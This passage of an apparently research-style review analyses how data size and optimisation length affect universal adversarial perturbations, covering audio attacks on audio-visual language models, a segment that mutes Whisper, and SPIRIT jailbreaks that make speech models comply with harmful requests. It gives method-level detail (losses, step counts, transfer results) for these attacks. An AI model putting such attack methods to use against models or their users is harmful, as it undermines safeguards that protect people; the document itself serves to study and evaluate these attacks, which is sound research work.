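The run with 2,000 examples is the clearest anomaly. It had more steps than the run with 1,000 examples that reached 64% and the run with 10,000 examples that reached 79%, so a result above 60% would have been unsurprising. Its score is identical to the one Hussain and colleagues report for the same loss in their main results, where they trained for 150 passes, so it is probably the same run.

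The weak result could come from an unlucky draw of 2,000 clips, but the same loss was also weak in other experiments. It reached 16.60% on Music-AVQA, a collection of questions about musical performances, after 150 passes on that dataset. Perturbations optimised on two other models, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni, reached 5.10% and 4.40% on those same models. The standard setup may therefore have differed from the stronger runs in some way other than the number of steps.

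The learning rate is one candidate. The paper describes two schedules but doesn't specify which one the nine runs used. The default schedule cuts the learning rate to a tenth when the loss hasn't improved for a set period. If the researchers counted that period in passes through the data, runs on larger sets kept the full rate for more steps. The other schedule, intended for runs of fixed length, raises the rate during a warm-up and then lowers it gradually to zero. Ignoring the warm-up, a run planned for 400,000 steps still has half its peak rate after 200,000, when the rate of a run planned for 200,000 has reached zero. Under this schedule, the result of a 200,000-step run would not show how a 400,000-step run was doing at its halfway point.

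Another problem is that early stopping may have made the number of steps partly a result of success, because a search continues while it keeps improving and ends when it gets stuck. The attack stops after 10 passes without a lower training loss, which takes more steps on larger sets. The first pass always counts as an improvement, so the attack cannot stop this way before 11 passes. The researchers must therefore have chosen the length of the two 10-pass runs or measured the perturbation partway through. The counts of 121,000 and 372,000 steps, however, look more like the result of automatic stops than planned lengths.

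The listed settings also include a maximum of 150 passes, but two of the runs with 1,000 examples exceed it, so at least those two must have used other settings.

The results may also depend on chance. Hussain and colleagues fixed their random seeds because they had found that success was "sensitive to random initialization". Fixing the seeds makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary with other seeds, and each of the nine combinations has only one reported result. A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that the variation between runs is large. With a loss that targets the audio encoder, one run reached 89.12% after 150 passes. Three others, with size bounds of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, continued until the training loss stopped improving, which took 209 to 265 passes. They reached only 49.2%, 51.89% and 73.51% respectively. A tight bound can't explain the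 73.51% result, because a bound of 1.0 allows every perturbation that the smaller bounds allow. The shorter run therefore beat this longer one by about 16 points with the same model and loss, and the paper doesn't explain why.

A late, sudden rise in the attack's success rate could explain several of these observations. When a model gives the correct answer a probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that answer's score is proportional to $1 - p$. Clips that the model answers correctly with 99% confidence therefore contribute very little at first, and the few clips with lower confidence dominate the gradient. Once the perturbation starts to lower the model's confidence on many clips, they all contribute more and progress speeds up. Success would then stay near 2% for a long time before rising quickly. If the timing of this rise varied between runs, one search could be at 79% after 200,000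 steps while another was still at 2%. This is only a hypothesis, but measuring success throughout each run would test it.

### Small steps and a large bound

The step size may also make long searches look more valuable than they are. Adam moves each audio sample by at most roughly 0.0001 per step, so a sample needs at least 3,000 steps to go from 0 to 0.3 and 10,000 to reach 1.0. The image attack described earlier, with a step of 2, can reach its bound of 8 in four steps.

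The audio search is slower still if different clips push the same sample in different directions. If those directions are random, the moves mostly cancel, and the sample drifts by only about $0.0001 \times \sqrt{200{,}000} \approx 0.045$ over 200,000 steps. A higher learning rate might achieve the same result in far fewer steps. Hussain and colleagues list only one initial learning rate, so their experiment can't show whether a longer search helps in itself or only makes up for a low learning rate.

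The audio bounds of 0.3 to 1.0 are very loose. They let each value move by 15% to 50% of the full range, compared with about 3% for an image bound of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For the loss used in the nine runs, the researchers measured a signal-to-noise ratio of −11.48 decibels, so the perturbation had about 14 times as much energy as the original sound. The abstract describes attacks that succeed at a ratio of 0 decibels or better, but those attacks used other losses, the best of which reached 56.21% on AVQA. The results on steps and data therefore come from the loudest kind of attack in the study and may not hold for perturbations that a listener would overlook.

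### The effect of the loss

Hussain and colleagues also compared six losses and their sum, each after 150 passes on AVQA. Besides lowering the probability of the correct answer, they tried:

- pushing the audio encoder's output away from its output for the clean sound, as measured by cosine similarity
- reducing the attention that the language model pays to the video
- increasing the attention it pays to the audio
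- making its attention patterns random
- pushing the language model's internal states away from their clean values

| Loss | Success on AVQA | Success on Music-AVQA | Signal-to-noise ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct-answer probability | 10.27% | 10.74% | −11.48 dB |
| Audio encoder output | 89.12% | 12.92% | −1.77 dB |
| Attention to video | 18.72% | 7.94% | −1.02 dB |
| Attention to audio | 56.21% | 9.81% | 0.33 dB |
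| Random attention | 17.24% | 9.81% | 0.05 dB |
| Internal states | 15.13% | 10.28% | 0.56 dB |
| All combined | 96.03% | 13.80% | −6.23 dB |

With the same number of passes, switching the loss changed the success rate on AVQA by as much as 86 percentage points. The encoder loss also did well when the researchers trained on Music-AVQA, reaching 89.07% compared with 16.60% for the correct-answer loss. Success also depended on which layers the internal-state loss covered. Applying it to the first 10 of the language model's 28 layers gave 32.85%, compared with 15.13% for all 28.

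Computing the encoder loss requires only the audio encoder and the layer that connects it to the language model, so each gradient evaluation could take much less compute. The encoder loss also requires no questions or correct answers, so training examples are easier to collect. Because cosine similarity can't go below −1, no single clip can dominate the average. The correct-answer loss has no such limit, although the attack caps the size of each gradient.

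Even so, these results don't establish that the encoder loss is stronger at every training length. With 10,000 examples and 500,000 steps, the correct-answer loss reached 93.15%, above the encoder loss's 89.12%. The comparison after 150 passes may mostly show that the encoder loss reaches a similar result sooner. That still matters to an attacker with little computing time, who could gain more from a better loss than from extra steps or data.

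Some of the smaller differences are hard to trust. An attack success rate of 18.72% for the video-attention loss implies that accuracy falls to at most 82%, even if the attack corrects every answer that was originally wrong, but the researchers report 92.0% in another table. The random-attention loss has a similar discrepancy. The figures may come from different runs or different test inputs.

### Weak transfer to other models and sounds

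The perturbations worked poorly outside the setting they were optimised for. Those optimised on AVQA with the combined loss scored 96.03% on AVQA but only 13.80% on Music-AVQA. In the other direction, those optimised on Music-AVQA with the encoder loss scored 89.07% on Music-AVQA and 2.30% on AVQA. More clips of the same kind wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the theory of estimation error assumes that training examples and test inputs come from the same source. Mixing music and everyday sounds in the training set might help, but the researchers didn't try it.

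Perturbations from AVQA appeared to do better on AVSD, a dataset where the model writes a description and another language model judges whether it is correct. Success rates ranged from 41.53% to 59.48%. However, the correct-answer loss reached 50.43% on AVSD but only 10.27% on AVQA. Such a high rate for a weak attack suggests that many verdicts flip after any change to the sound, and a control with random noise would show how many.

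Transfer between models was also low. The correct-answer perturbation from VideoLLaMA2 reached 4.61% on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.62% on Qwen 3 Omni. But this was apparently the perturbation from the run with 2,000 examples, which reached only 10.27% on VideoLLaMA2 itself, so it can't show much about transfer. Testing the perturbation that reached 93.15% would be more informative, and would also show whether the extra steps had made it more specific to VideoLLaMA2.

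The encoder loss gives somewhat better evidence, because it was effective on the model it was optimised on. Its perturbation reduced the cosine similarity between clean and attacked audio to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2's encoder, but only to 0.75 and 0.70 on the two Qwen models' encoders. The speech recogniser Whisper looks like an exception, with success rates of 98.20% for the correct-answer loss and 97.38% for the encoder loss. Hussain and colleagues attribute this to distortion. A recogniser receives only sound, so drowning out the speech is enough to make it fail, whereas VideoLLaMA2 can still answer many questions from the pictures.

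### The published version and replication

Hussain and colleagues published a later version at the July 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It covers four models instead of three and adds tests that simulate room acoustics. The abstract still states that the attacks "benefit more from extended optimization than increased data scale".

They write in the January version's ethics statement that they provide no code someone could use directly for attacks. The July version's abstract names a project website. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, a catalogue of published attacks, lists the findings as reported by the paper, with no documented independent reproduction. This entry is weak evidence that nobody has tried to reproduce them, but until a replication appears, the claim depends on one research group and one run for each combination.

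### A grid of runs that would settle the claim

A decisive experiment would cross several numbers of training examples with several numbers of steps, and repeat every combination. For the same model and loss, a reasonable design is:

- Use 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 training examples. For each size, draw five random sets of clips and run each with its own seed.
- Run every search for 400,000 steps and save the perturbation after 25,000, 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000. Keep the learning rate constant and switch off early stopping, so that the five saved perturbations are points on one curve.
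- Fix the size bound, starting sound and batch size. Choose the learning rate beforehand by trying several values on separate clips.
- Measure success on the same 2,000 test inputs throughout, and also on the training examples.

Each run covers all five step counts, so this takes 30 runs and 12 million steps in total. Hussain and colleagues report 20 to 25 GPU-hours for a single run and about 2,500 for the whole study. The grid would need about 600 GPU-hours if the longest of the nine runs took 25 hours, or about 2,400 if the shortest took 20. Even the higher figure is within what the original study used.

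The grid has 20 starting points for comparing doubling the steps with doubling the examples. The claim holds at a starting point if doubling the steps improves the attack more, and by more than the variation between repeats can explain. If the curves for 500 and 16,000 examples coincide up to 400,000 steps, extra data doesn't help in this range. If the 500-example curve levels off early while success on its training examples keeps rising, the attack needs more data.

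Five repeats may be too few. If results typically vary by 20 points between runs, the difference between two averages of five has a standard error of about 13 points, and only gaps above 25 points or so would be convincing. A smaller first test would be to repeat the strangest comparison, 10,000 against 20,000 examples at 200,000 steps, ten times each. This would take 4 million steps, or roughly 200 to 800 GPU-hours. If results for both sizes range from 2% to 80%, the original 77-point difference was probably chance. If the difference persists when the learning rate depends only on the number of steps, then seeing the same clips repeatedly does help, and the theory is incomplete.

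The experimenter should then repeat at least part of the grid with the encoder loss. Training is faster with this loss than with the correct-answer loss, so the optimisation error should shrink earlier, and extra examples may start to help after fewer steps.

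## Experiments that varied the number of training examples

Eight studies published between 2016 and 2023 made shared perturbations from training sets of different sizes. More examples usually helped, with the largest gains when the training set was small. But readers cannot confirm for any of these studies that the number of optimisation steps stayed the same as the training set grew, so part of the apparent benefit of more data may come from taking more steps.

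### Three early image studies

The original attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues processes one image at a time and stops when the fooling rate on the training set reaches a target. With 10,000 ImageNet images, it fooled GoogLeNet on 78.9% of unseen images. With 500 images, the rate was only about 30%, according to a comparison in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020). The stopping rule does not fix the number of steps or passes through the data, and a small set can reach the target after few updates. The lower rate with 500 images may therefore be due to a shorter search as well as a smaller sample.

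Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a small generator network to turn random numbers into a perturbation. Against ResNet-101, a CIFAR-10 classifier, they reported these results:

- 50 training images gave an error rate of 17.1%. The classifier already got 6.25% of clean images wrong, so the perturbation added only about 11 points.
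- 10,000 images, a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, gave 80.2%.
- All 50,000 images gave 85.1%.

The listed settings are 500 passes at batch size 128, but the paper doesn't specify whether the smaller sets had the same number of passes. If they did, the attack took 500 steps with 50 images, 39,500 with 10,000 and 195,500 with 50,000. The perturbation also starts at a tenth of its permitted size or less and grows only when the training loss stops improving, so a run of 500 steps could have ended before the perturbation reached full size. The increase from 17.1% to 80.2% could therefore come from more data, more steps or both.

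The much smaller gain from 10,000 to 50,000 images is easier to interpret. Because the number of passes was fixed, the data and the steps both grew fivefold, but the gain was only 5 points. Neither can have helped much, unless one of them did harm. With passes fixed, a plateau is therefore better evidence than a rise, which could come from either more data or more steps.

Shafahi and colleagues attacked Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, and found that success improved sharply once the training images outnumbered the 1,000 classes. They made fewer passes over larger sets, so sets of up to 8,000 images got no more compute than the set of 2,000. The improvement therefore probably came more from the additional data than from a longer search. Of the image studies, this one comes closest to a fair test.

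The match between the number of images and the number of classes may be a coincidence rather than a sign that an attacker needs one image per class. If the images were drawn at random from equally common classes, 1,000 of them would miss about 37% of the classes and 2,000 would miss about 14%. Other attacks also work with far fewer images than classes.

### Small training sets with other kinds of attack

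The attack of Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, called GUAP, can distort an image as well as add a perturbation to it. The distortion shifts image content by small fractions of a pixel, in the same pattern for every image. They tested four training sets of 500 to 4,000 images against GoogLeNet:

- With a perturbation alone, bounded at about 10 on the pixel scale, GUAP needed 4,000 images to fool the network on about 80% of unseen images.
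- With the distortion and a slightly smaller perturbation, it reached about the same rate with 1,000 images, and more than 60% with 500.
- With the distortion and the full-sized perturbation, 1,000 images were enough for more than 95%. In their main experiment, 10,000 images gave 97.8%.

In the last case, using ten times as much data added less than 3 points. But the distortion lets the attacker change the image in ways that the usual size bound doesn't cover, so the combined attack is less constrained as well as less dependent on data. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues don't give the number of passes for any of the sets.

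*Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) used even fewer images. Its attack, DUAttack, uses only the label that the network assigns to each image, not gradients. At each iteration it tests adding and subtracting a small amount along a diagonal stripe of pixels, and keeps whichever change fools more of the training images. A momentum term carries part of the earlier changes forward.

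A perturbation computed from 32 images was enough to fool VGG16 on more than half of 10,000 unseen ImageNet images, and the success rate rose as the number of training images grew to 256. In a separate experiment, 500 training images gave a success rate of 77.4%. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of about 4,000 on the pixel scale, close to the 3,880 of a perturbation that changes every value by 10.

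Wu and colleagues may have run the missing experiment with fixed steps, but they don't give the batch size, which is needed to confirm it. They set the number of iterations to 1,000 throughout, and in their formulas this number applies to each batch of images. If all the images fitted into one batch, the total number of steps was fixed. Otherwise it grew with the training set.

Even with a fixed number of steps, using more images in this attack improves the search itself as well as reducing estimation error. The attack chooses between two versions by counting the images each one fools, and with 32 images many of these comparisons will be tied or decided by one image. A larger set makes each choice more reliable but requires more queries to the network. With a single batch, 1,000 iterations take about 64,000 queries for 32 images and 512,000 for 256.

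### Gradient aggregation as a substitute for data

An attacker might need fewer examples with a better update rule. In *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues tested one such rule, motivated by a weakness of the usual sign-based steps.

When batches are small, the gradient changes a lot from one batch to the next, and an attack that uses only the gradient's sign loses much of its progress. If the gradient for one pixel is −0.01 on one batch and +1.00 on the next, the attack moves the pixel down and then back up by the same amount, even though the gradients add up to +0.99 and strongly favour moving up. Larger batches give steadier gradients, but Liu and colleagues argue that with them the attack tends to settle on sharp peaks of the loss, which suit the training images but not others.

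Their method, stochastic gradient aggregation, tries to avoid both problems. One update works as follows:

- The attack takes a large batch of 250 images and makes a temporary copy of the current perturbation.
- It draws a few images from the batch, computes their gradient at the temporary perturbation, and moves the temporary perturbation by one sign-based step.
- It repeats this 100 to 500 times, depending on the network, and keeps a running sum of the gradients.
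- It discards the temporary perturbation and moves the real one by a single step, using the sign of the sum.

The small batches keep some randomness in the search, while summing the gradients preserves the size of each one until the end. The table compares this method with the ordinary stochastic method of Shafahi and colleagues, at a bound of 10 on the pixel scale. Each figure is the percentage of 50,000 ImageNet validation images whose label changed on the network used to make the perturbation.

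| Network | Ordinary, 500 images | Aggregation, 500 images | Ordinary, 10,000 images | Aggregation, 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 92.35 | 94.03 | 95.97 | 97.23 |
| VGG16 | 81.70 | 89.83 | 93.45 | 98.04 |
| VGG19 | 75.74 | 88.70 | 92.94 | 97.39 |
| GoogLeNet | 41.68 | 68.33 | 90.70 | 90.64 |
| ResNet152 | 23.44 | 52.12 | 90.75 | 93.16 |

On AlexNet and the two VGG networks, aggregation scored only 3 to 9 points lower with 500 images than with 10,000, partly because these networks are easy to attack with little data. Even the ordinary method lost less than 4 points on AlexNet.

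The better optimiser partly made up for having fewer images. With 500 images instead of 10,000, the ordinary method lost between 4 and 67 points, depending on the network, and switching to aggregation recovered 43% to 75% of that loss. Aggregation recovered three quarters of the loss on VGG19 but less than half on ResNet152, where it still fell 39 points short of the ordinary method with 10,000 images. The improvement is larger against the original one-image-at-a-time attack. On AlexNet and both VGG networks, aggregation with 500 images beat the original attack with 10,000 by 7 to 13 points.

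The table doesn't show how much of the loss came from a shortage of data. Liu and colleagues give 20 passes as their general setting, with one update per 250 images. If they also used this setting for the small set, the attack made 800 updates with 10,000 images and only 40 with 500. In that case, the gain from more data also includes the effect of 20 times as many updates, and the ordinary method's 23% on ResNet152 may come from stopping the optimisation too early.

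Aggregation also computes more gradients per update. The ordinary method computes 250, while aggregation computes 500 on AlexNet and GoogLeNet and 1,000 on the other three networks. To check whether the extra computation explained the gain, Liu and colleagues ran a version that keeps the temporary perturbation instead of discarding it. This version computes just as many gradients but did much worse, which is good evidence that the sum matters. But they made these perturbations on VGG16 and averaged the results over five networks, so the test mostly measures transfer. They also don't report it for the 500-image set.

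Running the ordinary attack on the same 500 images for 400 passes, or 800 updates, would help separate the effect of more steps from that of more data. If success on ResNet152 rose from 23% to near 90%, too few updates, rather than too few images, had limited the attack.

The ranking of methods also depended on the size of the training set. With 500 images, an older attack that trains a generator network reached 47.6% on ResNet152, twice the ordinary method's rate. With 10,000 images, the ordinary method did better, reaching 90.8% against the generator's 67.8%.

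### Speech and environmental sound

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) attacked Mozilla's version of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*. They counted an attack as successful if turning the resulting transcript back into the original meant changing more than half of the transcript's length. A perturbation trained on 1,000 recordings succeeded on 80.47% of test recordings.

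Their main results, which they describe as using 5,000 recordings, include the same figure, 80.47%, at the same size bound. Two separate runs are unlikely to match to two decimal places, so one of the two descriptions may be wrong. If both are correct, using five times as much data made no difference to this figure.

The attack also keeps making passes until its success on validation recordings reaches a target, so the size of the training set may mostly affect how long the attack takes. Neekhara and colleagues don't give the number of steps for each size, so their experiment can't show whether using more data reduced the steps needed.

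*Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) compared two attacks on classifiers of environmental sounds, such as dog barks and sirens. The greedy attack handles one clip at a time, like the original image attack. The penalty attack works on batches of 100 clips and minimises a sum of two terms, one for the loudness of the perturbation and one for how far the classifier is from a wrong answer. Both attacks stopped at 90% success on the training clips or after 100 iterations.

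With 1,000 training clips, the greedy and penalty attacks did about equally well on those clips but very differently on new ones. Against one network, the greedy attack succeeded on 91.1% of the training clips and 41.2% of the test clips, while the penalty attack succeeded on 90.0% and 87.6%. Both attacks had the same number of examples and nearly the same training success, so the 46-point difference on the test clips must come from how each attack used the examples. An attacker who had tried only the greedy attack would probably have concluded that 1,000 clips were too few.

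Abdoli and colleagues also ran the penalty attack with a single training clip. The resulting perturbations fooled another of the networks on an average of 69.8% of test clips, compared with 85.8% when the attack used 1,000 training clips. The single-clip result ranged from 56.1% to 79.6%, depending on the class of the training clip.

The single-clip attack took 19 iterations, or 19 gradient evaluations going by the researchers' pseudocode, compared with up to 10,000 for the larger set. However, the researchers made the attack push much further past the point where the label changes, and the resulting perturbation had about 60% more energy relative to the sound. The two attacks therefore differ in data, steps and loudness. Still, using 1,000 times as many clips added at most about 16 points over a crude attack, which is hard to reconcile with any general need for large training sets.

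### Attacks without real data

An attacker can even use no real examples. Fast Feature Fool, a 2017 attack, starts from random noise and changes it to produce the strongest possible responses in the network's layers. This still requires optimisation using gradients through the network.

Hayes and Danezis compared this attack with their own, which used 40,000 ImageNet images, under the same bound of 10 on the pixel scale:

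| Network | Error rate on clean images | Without data | With 40,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 29.0% | 41.1% | 84.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.6% | 36.9% | 88.1% |
| Inception-V3 | 22.8% | 33.7% | 77.1% |

The data-free attack raised the error rate by 11 to 15 percentage points, while the attack that used real images raised it by 54 to 67. Real images helped, although the two attacks also used different losses and search methods.

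In the same comparison on CIFAR-10, the data-free attack reached 36.5% against ResNet-101, more than double the 17.1% that Hayes and Danezis got from 50 real images. Having 50 images can't be worse than having none, since an attacker can ignore them. So the 50-image attack didn't make the best use of what it had, and its result is a poor guide to how well an attacker could do with 50 images.

Other attacks make their own training images. Wu and colleagues describe one that starts from noise and changes it until the network assigns it to a class with high confidence, then trains a generator on the resulting images. In effect, the attacker uses extra computation in place of existing data. Later data-free methods have trained on artificial jigsaw patterns or crops of the perturbation itself, so the gap may well be smaller for current methods than in the 2017 figures.

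### Where the returns level off

The table collects the main comparisons. The studies define success differently and use different bounds, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Study | Target | Training examples | Success | Held fixed as the set grew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | GoogLeNet | 500 → 10,000 | about 30% → 78.9% | Target success on training images |
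| Hayes and Danezis | ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 50 → 10,000 → 50,000 | 17.1% → 80.2% → 85.1% | Not stated, possibly 500 passes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Inception-V3 | 500 and upwards | Sharp rise above 1,000 | Neither; passes cut from 100 to 10 |
| Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, perturbation only | GoogLeNet | 4,000 → 10,000 | about 80% → 90.6% | Not stated |
| Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, with distortion | GoogLeNet | 1,000 → 10,000 | over 95% → 97.8% | Not stated |
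| Wu and colleagues | VGG16 | 32 → 500 | over 50% → 77.4% | 1,000 iterations per batch |
| Liu and colleagues, aggregation | VGG16 | 500 → 10,000 | 89.8% → 98.0% | Probably 20 passes |
| Liu and colleagues, aggregation | ResNet152 | 500 → 10,000 | 52.1% → 93.2% | Probably 20 passes |
| Neekhara and colleagues | DeepSpeech | 1,000 → 5,000 | 80.5% → 80.5% | Target success on validation recordings |
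| Abdoli and colleagues | Environmental sound classifier | 1 → 1,000 | 69.8% → 85.8% | Neither; loudness also changed |

For ImageNet classifiers, the gains from adding images seem to become small somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 images, depending on the network and the attack. GUAP with distortion hardly improved after 1,000 images, while GUAP without it gained about 10 more points after 4,000. Liu and colleagues also found that, for perturbations made on VGG16, success stopped rising beyond a certain number of images with both the ordinary method and aggregation. None of these image studies reported a drop like the one in *SoundBreak*, where the attack did far worse with 20,000 clips than with 10,000 at the same number of steps.

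Combining the studies wouldn't give a more precise threshold, because results for the same attack vary too much. With 500 training images and perturbations of similar length, the original attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled VGG16 on 57.8% of images in Wu and colleagues' tests and 25.3% in Liu and colleagues'. This 32-point difference is as large as many of the effects attributed to dataset size. The studies define success slightly differently, but the difference probably also reflects settings such as the stopping rule.

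The gap between training and test success is another way to judge whether more data would help, even when the number of steps isn't known. The best perturbation for the training examples does at least as well on them as $\delta^*$, the best perturbation for fresh inputs. On average, $\delta^*$ does as well on a random training set as on fresh inputs. So if the search has finished, the average gap between training and test performance is an upper limit on the estimation error, and therefore on how much adding examples could improve test performance. This holds strictly for the quantity the attack maximises, and only roughly for success rates.

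By this measure, estimation error was already small in most of these studies:

- The original image attack had a gap of at most 2.4 points with 10,000 images.
- With 5,000 images, Shafahi and colleagues' attack broke about 78% of correct predictions on training images and 72% on validation images for Inception V1. For VGG16 the figures were 72% and 68%.
- With what they describe as 5,000 recordings, Neekhara and colleagues had a gap of at most 2.8 points across five size bounds.
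- With 1,000 clips, Abdoli and colleagues' untargeted penalty attack had a gap of at most 7 points on five sound classifiers. Their greedy attack had gaps of up to 50 points.

Except for the greedy audio attack, these attacks would have gained little from more examples at the point where they stopped. But several stopped because they had reached a target, not because they could no longer improve. A longer search could have raised success on the training examples further and widened the gap between that and success on new examples, in which case more data would again have helped.

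## Experiments that varied the number of steps

An attacker can measure how much a longer search helps by keeping the training examples fixed and saving the perturbation at several points during the search. This takes little more computation than a single run, yet few researchers publish the resulting curve. Most report only the search length that worked for each model, or results at a handful of lengths. Judging by the available figures for speech models, longer searches help until the attack succeeds on nearly every input. On vision-language models, which take an image and text and write a reply, the success rate sometimes fell as the search continued.

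### A shared segment that silences Whisper

In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) attacked eight versions of the speech recogniser Whisper. They played a single 0.64-second segment before the speech, made up of 10,240 audio samples, each limited to 0.02 in absolute value. The segment was meant to make Whisper output the end-of-transcript marker as its first token, which would leave the transcript empty. Only an empty transcript counted as a success.

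They optimised a segment for each version of Whisper on 2,864 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and tested it on 2,939 others. The last column gives two success rates because each size of Whisper has an English-only and a multilingual version. The numbers of steps and gradient evaluations are calculated from the passes and batch sizes.

| Whisper size | Passes | Batch size | Steps | Gradient evaluations | Success on test recordings |
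| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny (39 million parameters) | 40 | 16 | 7,160 | 114,560 | 99.7%, 99.6% |
| Base (74 million) | 40 | 16 | 7,160 | 114,560 | 99.0%, 99.5% |
| Small (244 million) | 120 | 16 | 21,480 | 343,680 | 98.6%, 98.7% |
| Medium (769 million) | 160 | 4 | 114,560 | 458,240 | 99.5%, 97.8% |

Raina and colleagues write that larger models need more passes. From the tiny to the medium models, the passes and the gradient evaluations both increased fourfold, but the steps increased sixteenfold because the medium models only fitted into memory at batch size 4. The increase in steps therefore exaggerates how much harder the medium models were to attack.

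These lengths were sufficient but may not have been necessary. Raina and colleagues don't show how success changed with the number of passes, so the medium models might have reached 90% after 20 passes and gained only the last few percentage points over the other 140.

The learning rate was 0.001, so the optimiser could move an audio sample from zero to its bound in about 20 steps. In *SoundBreak*, the same change took at least 3,000 steps. If the tiny models needed close to 7,160 steps, then a low learning rate isn't the only reason shared audio perturbations take so long to optimise.

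### Whether the segment could overfit

Raina and colleagues observed that extra passes only made the attack stronger, and concluded that "there is no risk of overfitting". They attribute this to the small number of values the search adjusts. A segment has 10,240, while speech recognition models have up to hundreds of millions of weights.

Whisper's weights stay frozen during the attack, so the search can't use them to memorise anything. The relevant comparison is between the number of values the search can adjust and the number of recordings it has to fit, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. In ordinary regression, a model with more adjustable values than data points can usually fit the data perfectly, even if the data are noise. By that simple count, overfitting would be a real possibility.

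Fort's experiment with random targets suggests a better argument for the same conclusion. Each of his image perturbations could control about 160 images. Assuming the usual image size of 150,528 values, that is about 940 values per image controlled. At that rate, a segment of 10,240 values could control about 11 recordings by memorising them separately, far fewer than 2,864. The rate may well differ for audio, and sending each input to its own random class is harder than producing the same output every time. Still, the gap is so wide that the segment probably exploits a response that Whisper has to almost any recording.

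The test results support this more directly. Success on the training recordings can't exceed 100%, and success on the test recordings was at least 97.8%, so the gap between them was at most 2.2 percentage points. The segments also muted Whisper on 92% to 100% of recordings from three other collections, which contained talks, television broadcasts and short clips read by volunteers.

The segments were less reliable when the task changed. Raina and colleagues optimised them for transcription, then had the multilingual models translate French, German, Russian and Korean speech into English. The segment for the tiny model still worked on at least 94% of recordings in each language. For the base model, success ranged from 8% to 73%, and for the medium model from 11% to 51%. The segments for the tiny and base models had the same number of training passes, so longer training can't explain why their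 results differed. More English audiobooks might not have helped, because both the language and the task had changed.

The claim about overfitting is based on observation and covers up to 160 passes over 2,864 recordings. An attacker with 50 recordings could still overfit, since theory predicts overfitting after fewer steps when there are fewer examples.

For the base models, Raina and colleagues also had to repeat the search to find a strong enough segment, using two random starting points for the multilingual version and three for the English-only version. The attempts for each model presumably used the same data, bound and number of passes, and differed only in starting point. A researcher who ran the search once might have concluded that 40 passes were too few, when a different starting point was enough. The same problem affects any comparison based on one run per length, including the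 nine runs in *SoundBreak*.

### Per-input attacks on speech language models

A per-input attack has no training examples to overfit, so its step counts are easier to interpret. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, two open models that follow spoken instructions. The attacks were jailbreaks, meant to make the models comply with requests they would normally refuse. The experiment used 246 harmful requests, each spoken in three synthetic voices, and allowed up to 1,000 steps per recording. Without an attack, neither model complied with any request, and random noise made no difference.

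Attacks on LLaMA-Omni reached 80% success after 400 to 700 steps, and attacks on Qwen2-Audio after 600 to 800. By the end of the search, average success was 91.69% on LLaMA-Omni and 79.47% on Qwen2-Audio.

The Qwen2-Audio figures are not fully consistent. Its average never reached 80%, and for one topic the final rate was only 60% with two of the three voices. The 80% may refer only to recordings on which the attack eventually succeeded, or the range may leave out topics that never reached 80%. The step counts are only rough evidence that the attack succeeded sooner on LLaMA-Omni.

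The number of steps an attack needs also depends on their size. Djanibekov and colleagues found that attacks failed more often with larger steps, probably because larger steps overshoot. An attacker who takes smaller steps may need more of them but succeed on more recordings.

If the search stops as soon as the attack on a recording succeeds, a higher limit on steps can't reduce the success rate. For a perturbation shared across inputs, more steps can reduce it, because an update that makes the attack succeed on one input can also make it fail on another.

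Attacking all 738 recordings took up to 738,000 gradient evaluations for each speech language model, while the longest Whisper search took 458,240. A new recording would require several hundred more evaluations for a speech language model but none for Whisper. The models and goals differ too much for these totals to show which attack is harder.

### The shape of a saturating curve

How much would Djanibekov and colleagues have gained from a limit of 2,000 steps? A simple model of diminishing returns gives a rough idea. Suppose that a share $A_\infty$ of inputs can be broken at all, and that each of these has the same small chance, $1/\tau$, of breaking at every step until it does. The success rate after $T$ steps is then approximately

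$$A(T) = A_\infty\left(1 - e^{-T/\tau}\right).$$

This is a saturating exponential. $A_\infty$ is the ceiling, and $\tau$ is the number of steps needed to break about 63% of the breakable inputs. The curve rises steeply at first and flattens as fewer of these inputs remain.

For LLaMA-Omni, take 80% success at 550 steps, the middle of the published range, and 91.69% at 1,000. Dividing one equation by the other removes the ceiling:

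$$\frac{1 - e^{-1000/\tau}}{1 - e^{-550/\tau}} = \frac{91.69}{80}.$$

Solving this numerically gives $\tau \approx 298$, and putting that back into either equation gives $A_\infty \approx 95\%$. The curve then predicts:

| Steps | Predicted success | Gain from the last doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 54% | – |
| 500 | 77% | 23 points |
| 1,000 | 92% | 14 points |
| 2,000 | 95% | 3 points |

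On these assumptions, the search was already close to its ceiling at 1,000 steps, and doubling the compute would have added little.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 550 steps, though. If LLaMA-Omni reached 80% at 400 steps, the ceiling is 92%, and doubling the step limit would raise the success rate by less than 1 percentage point. If it took 700 steps, the formula gives a ceiling of 106%, which is impossible, so the curve must have a different shape. Two points are enough to calculate the formula's two unknowns, but testing the formula would take success rates at four or five different step counts.

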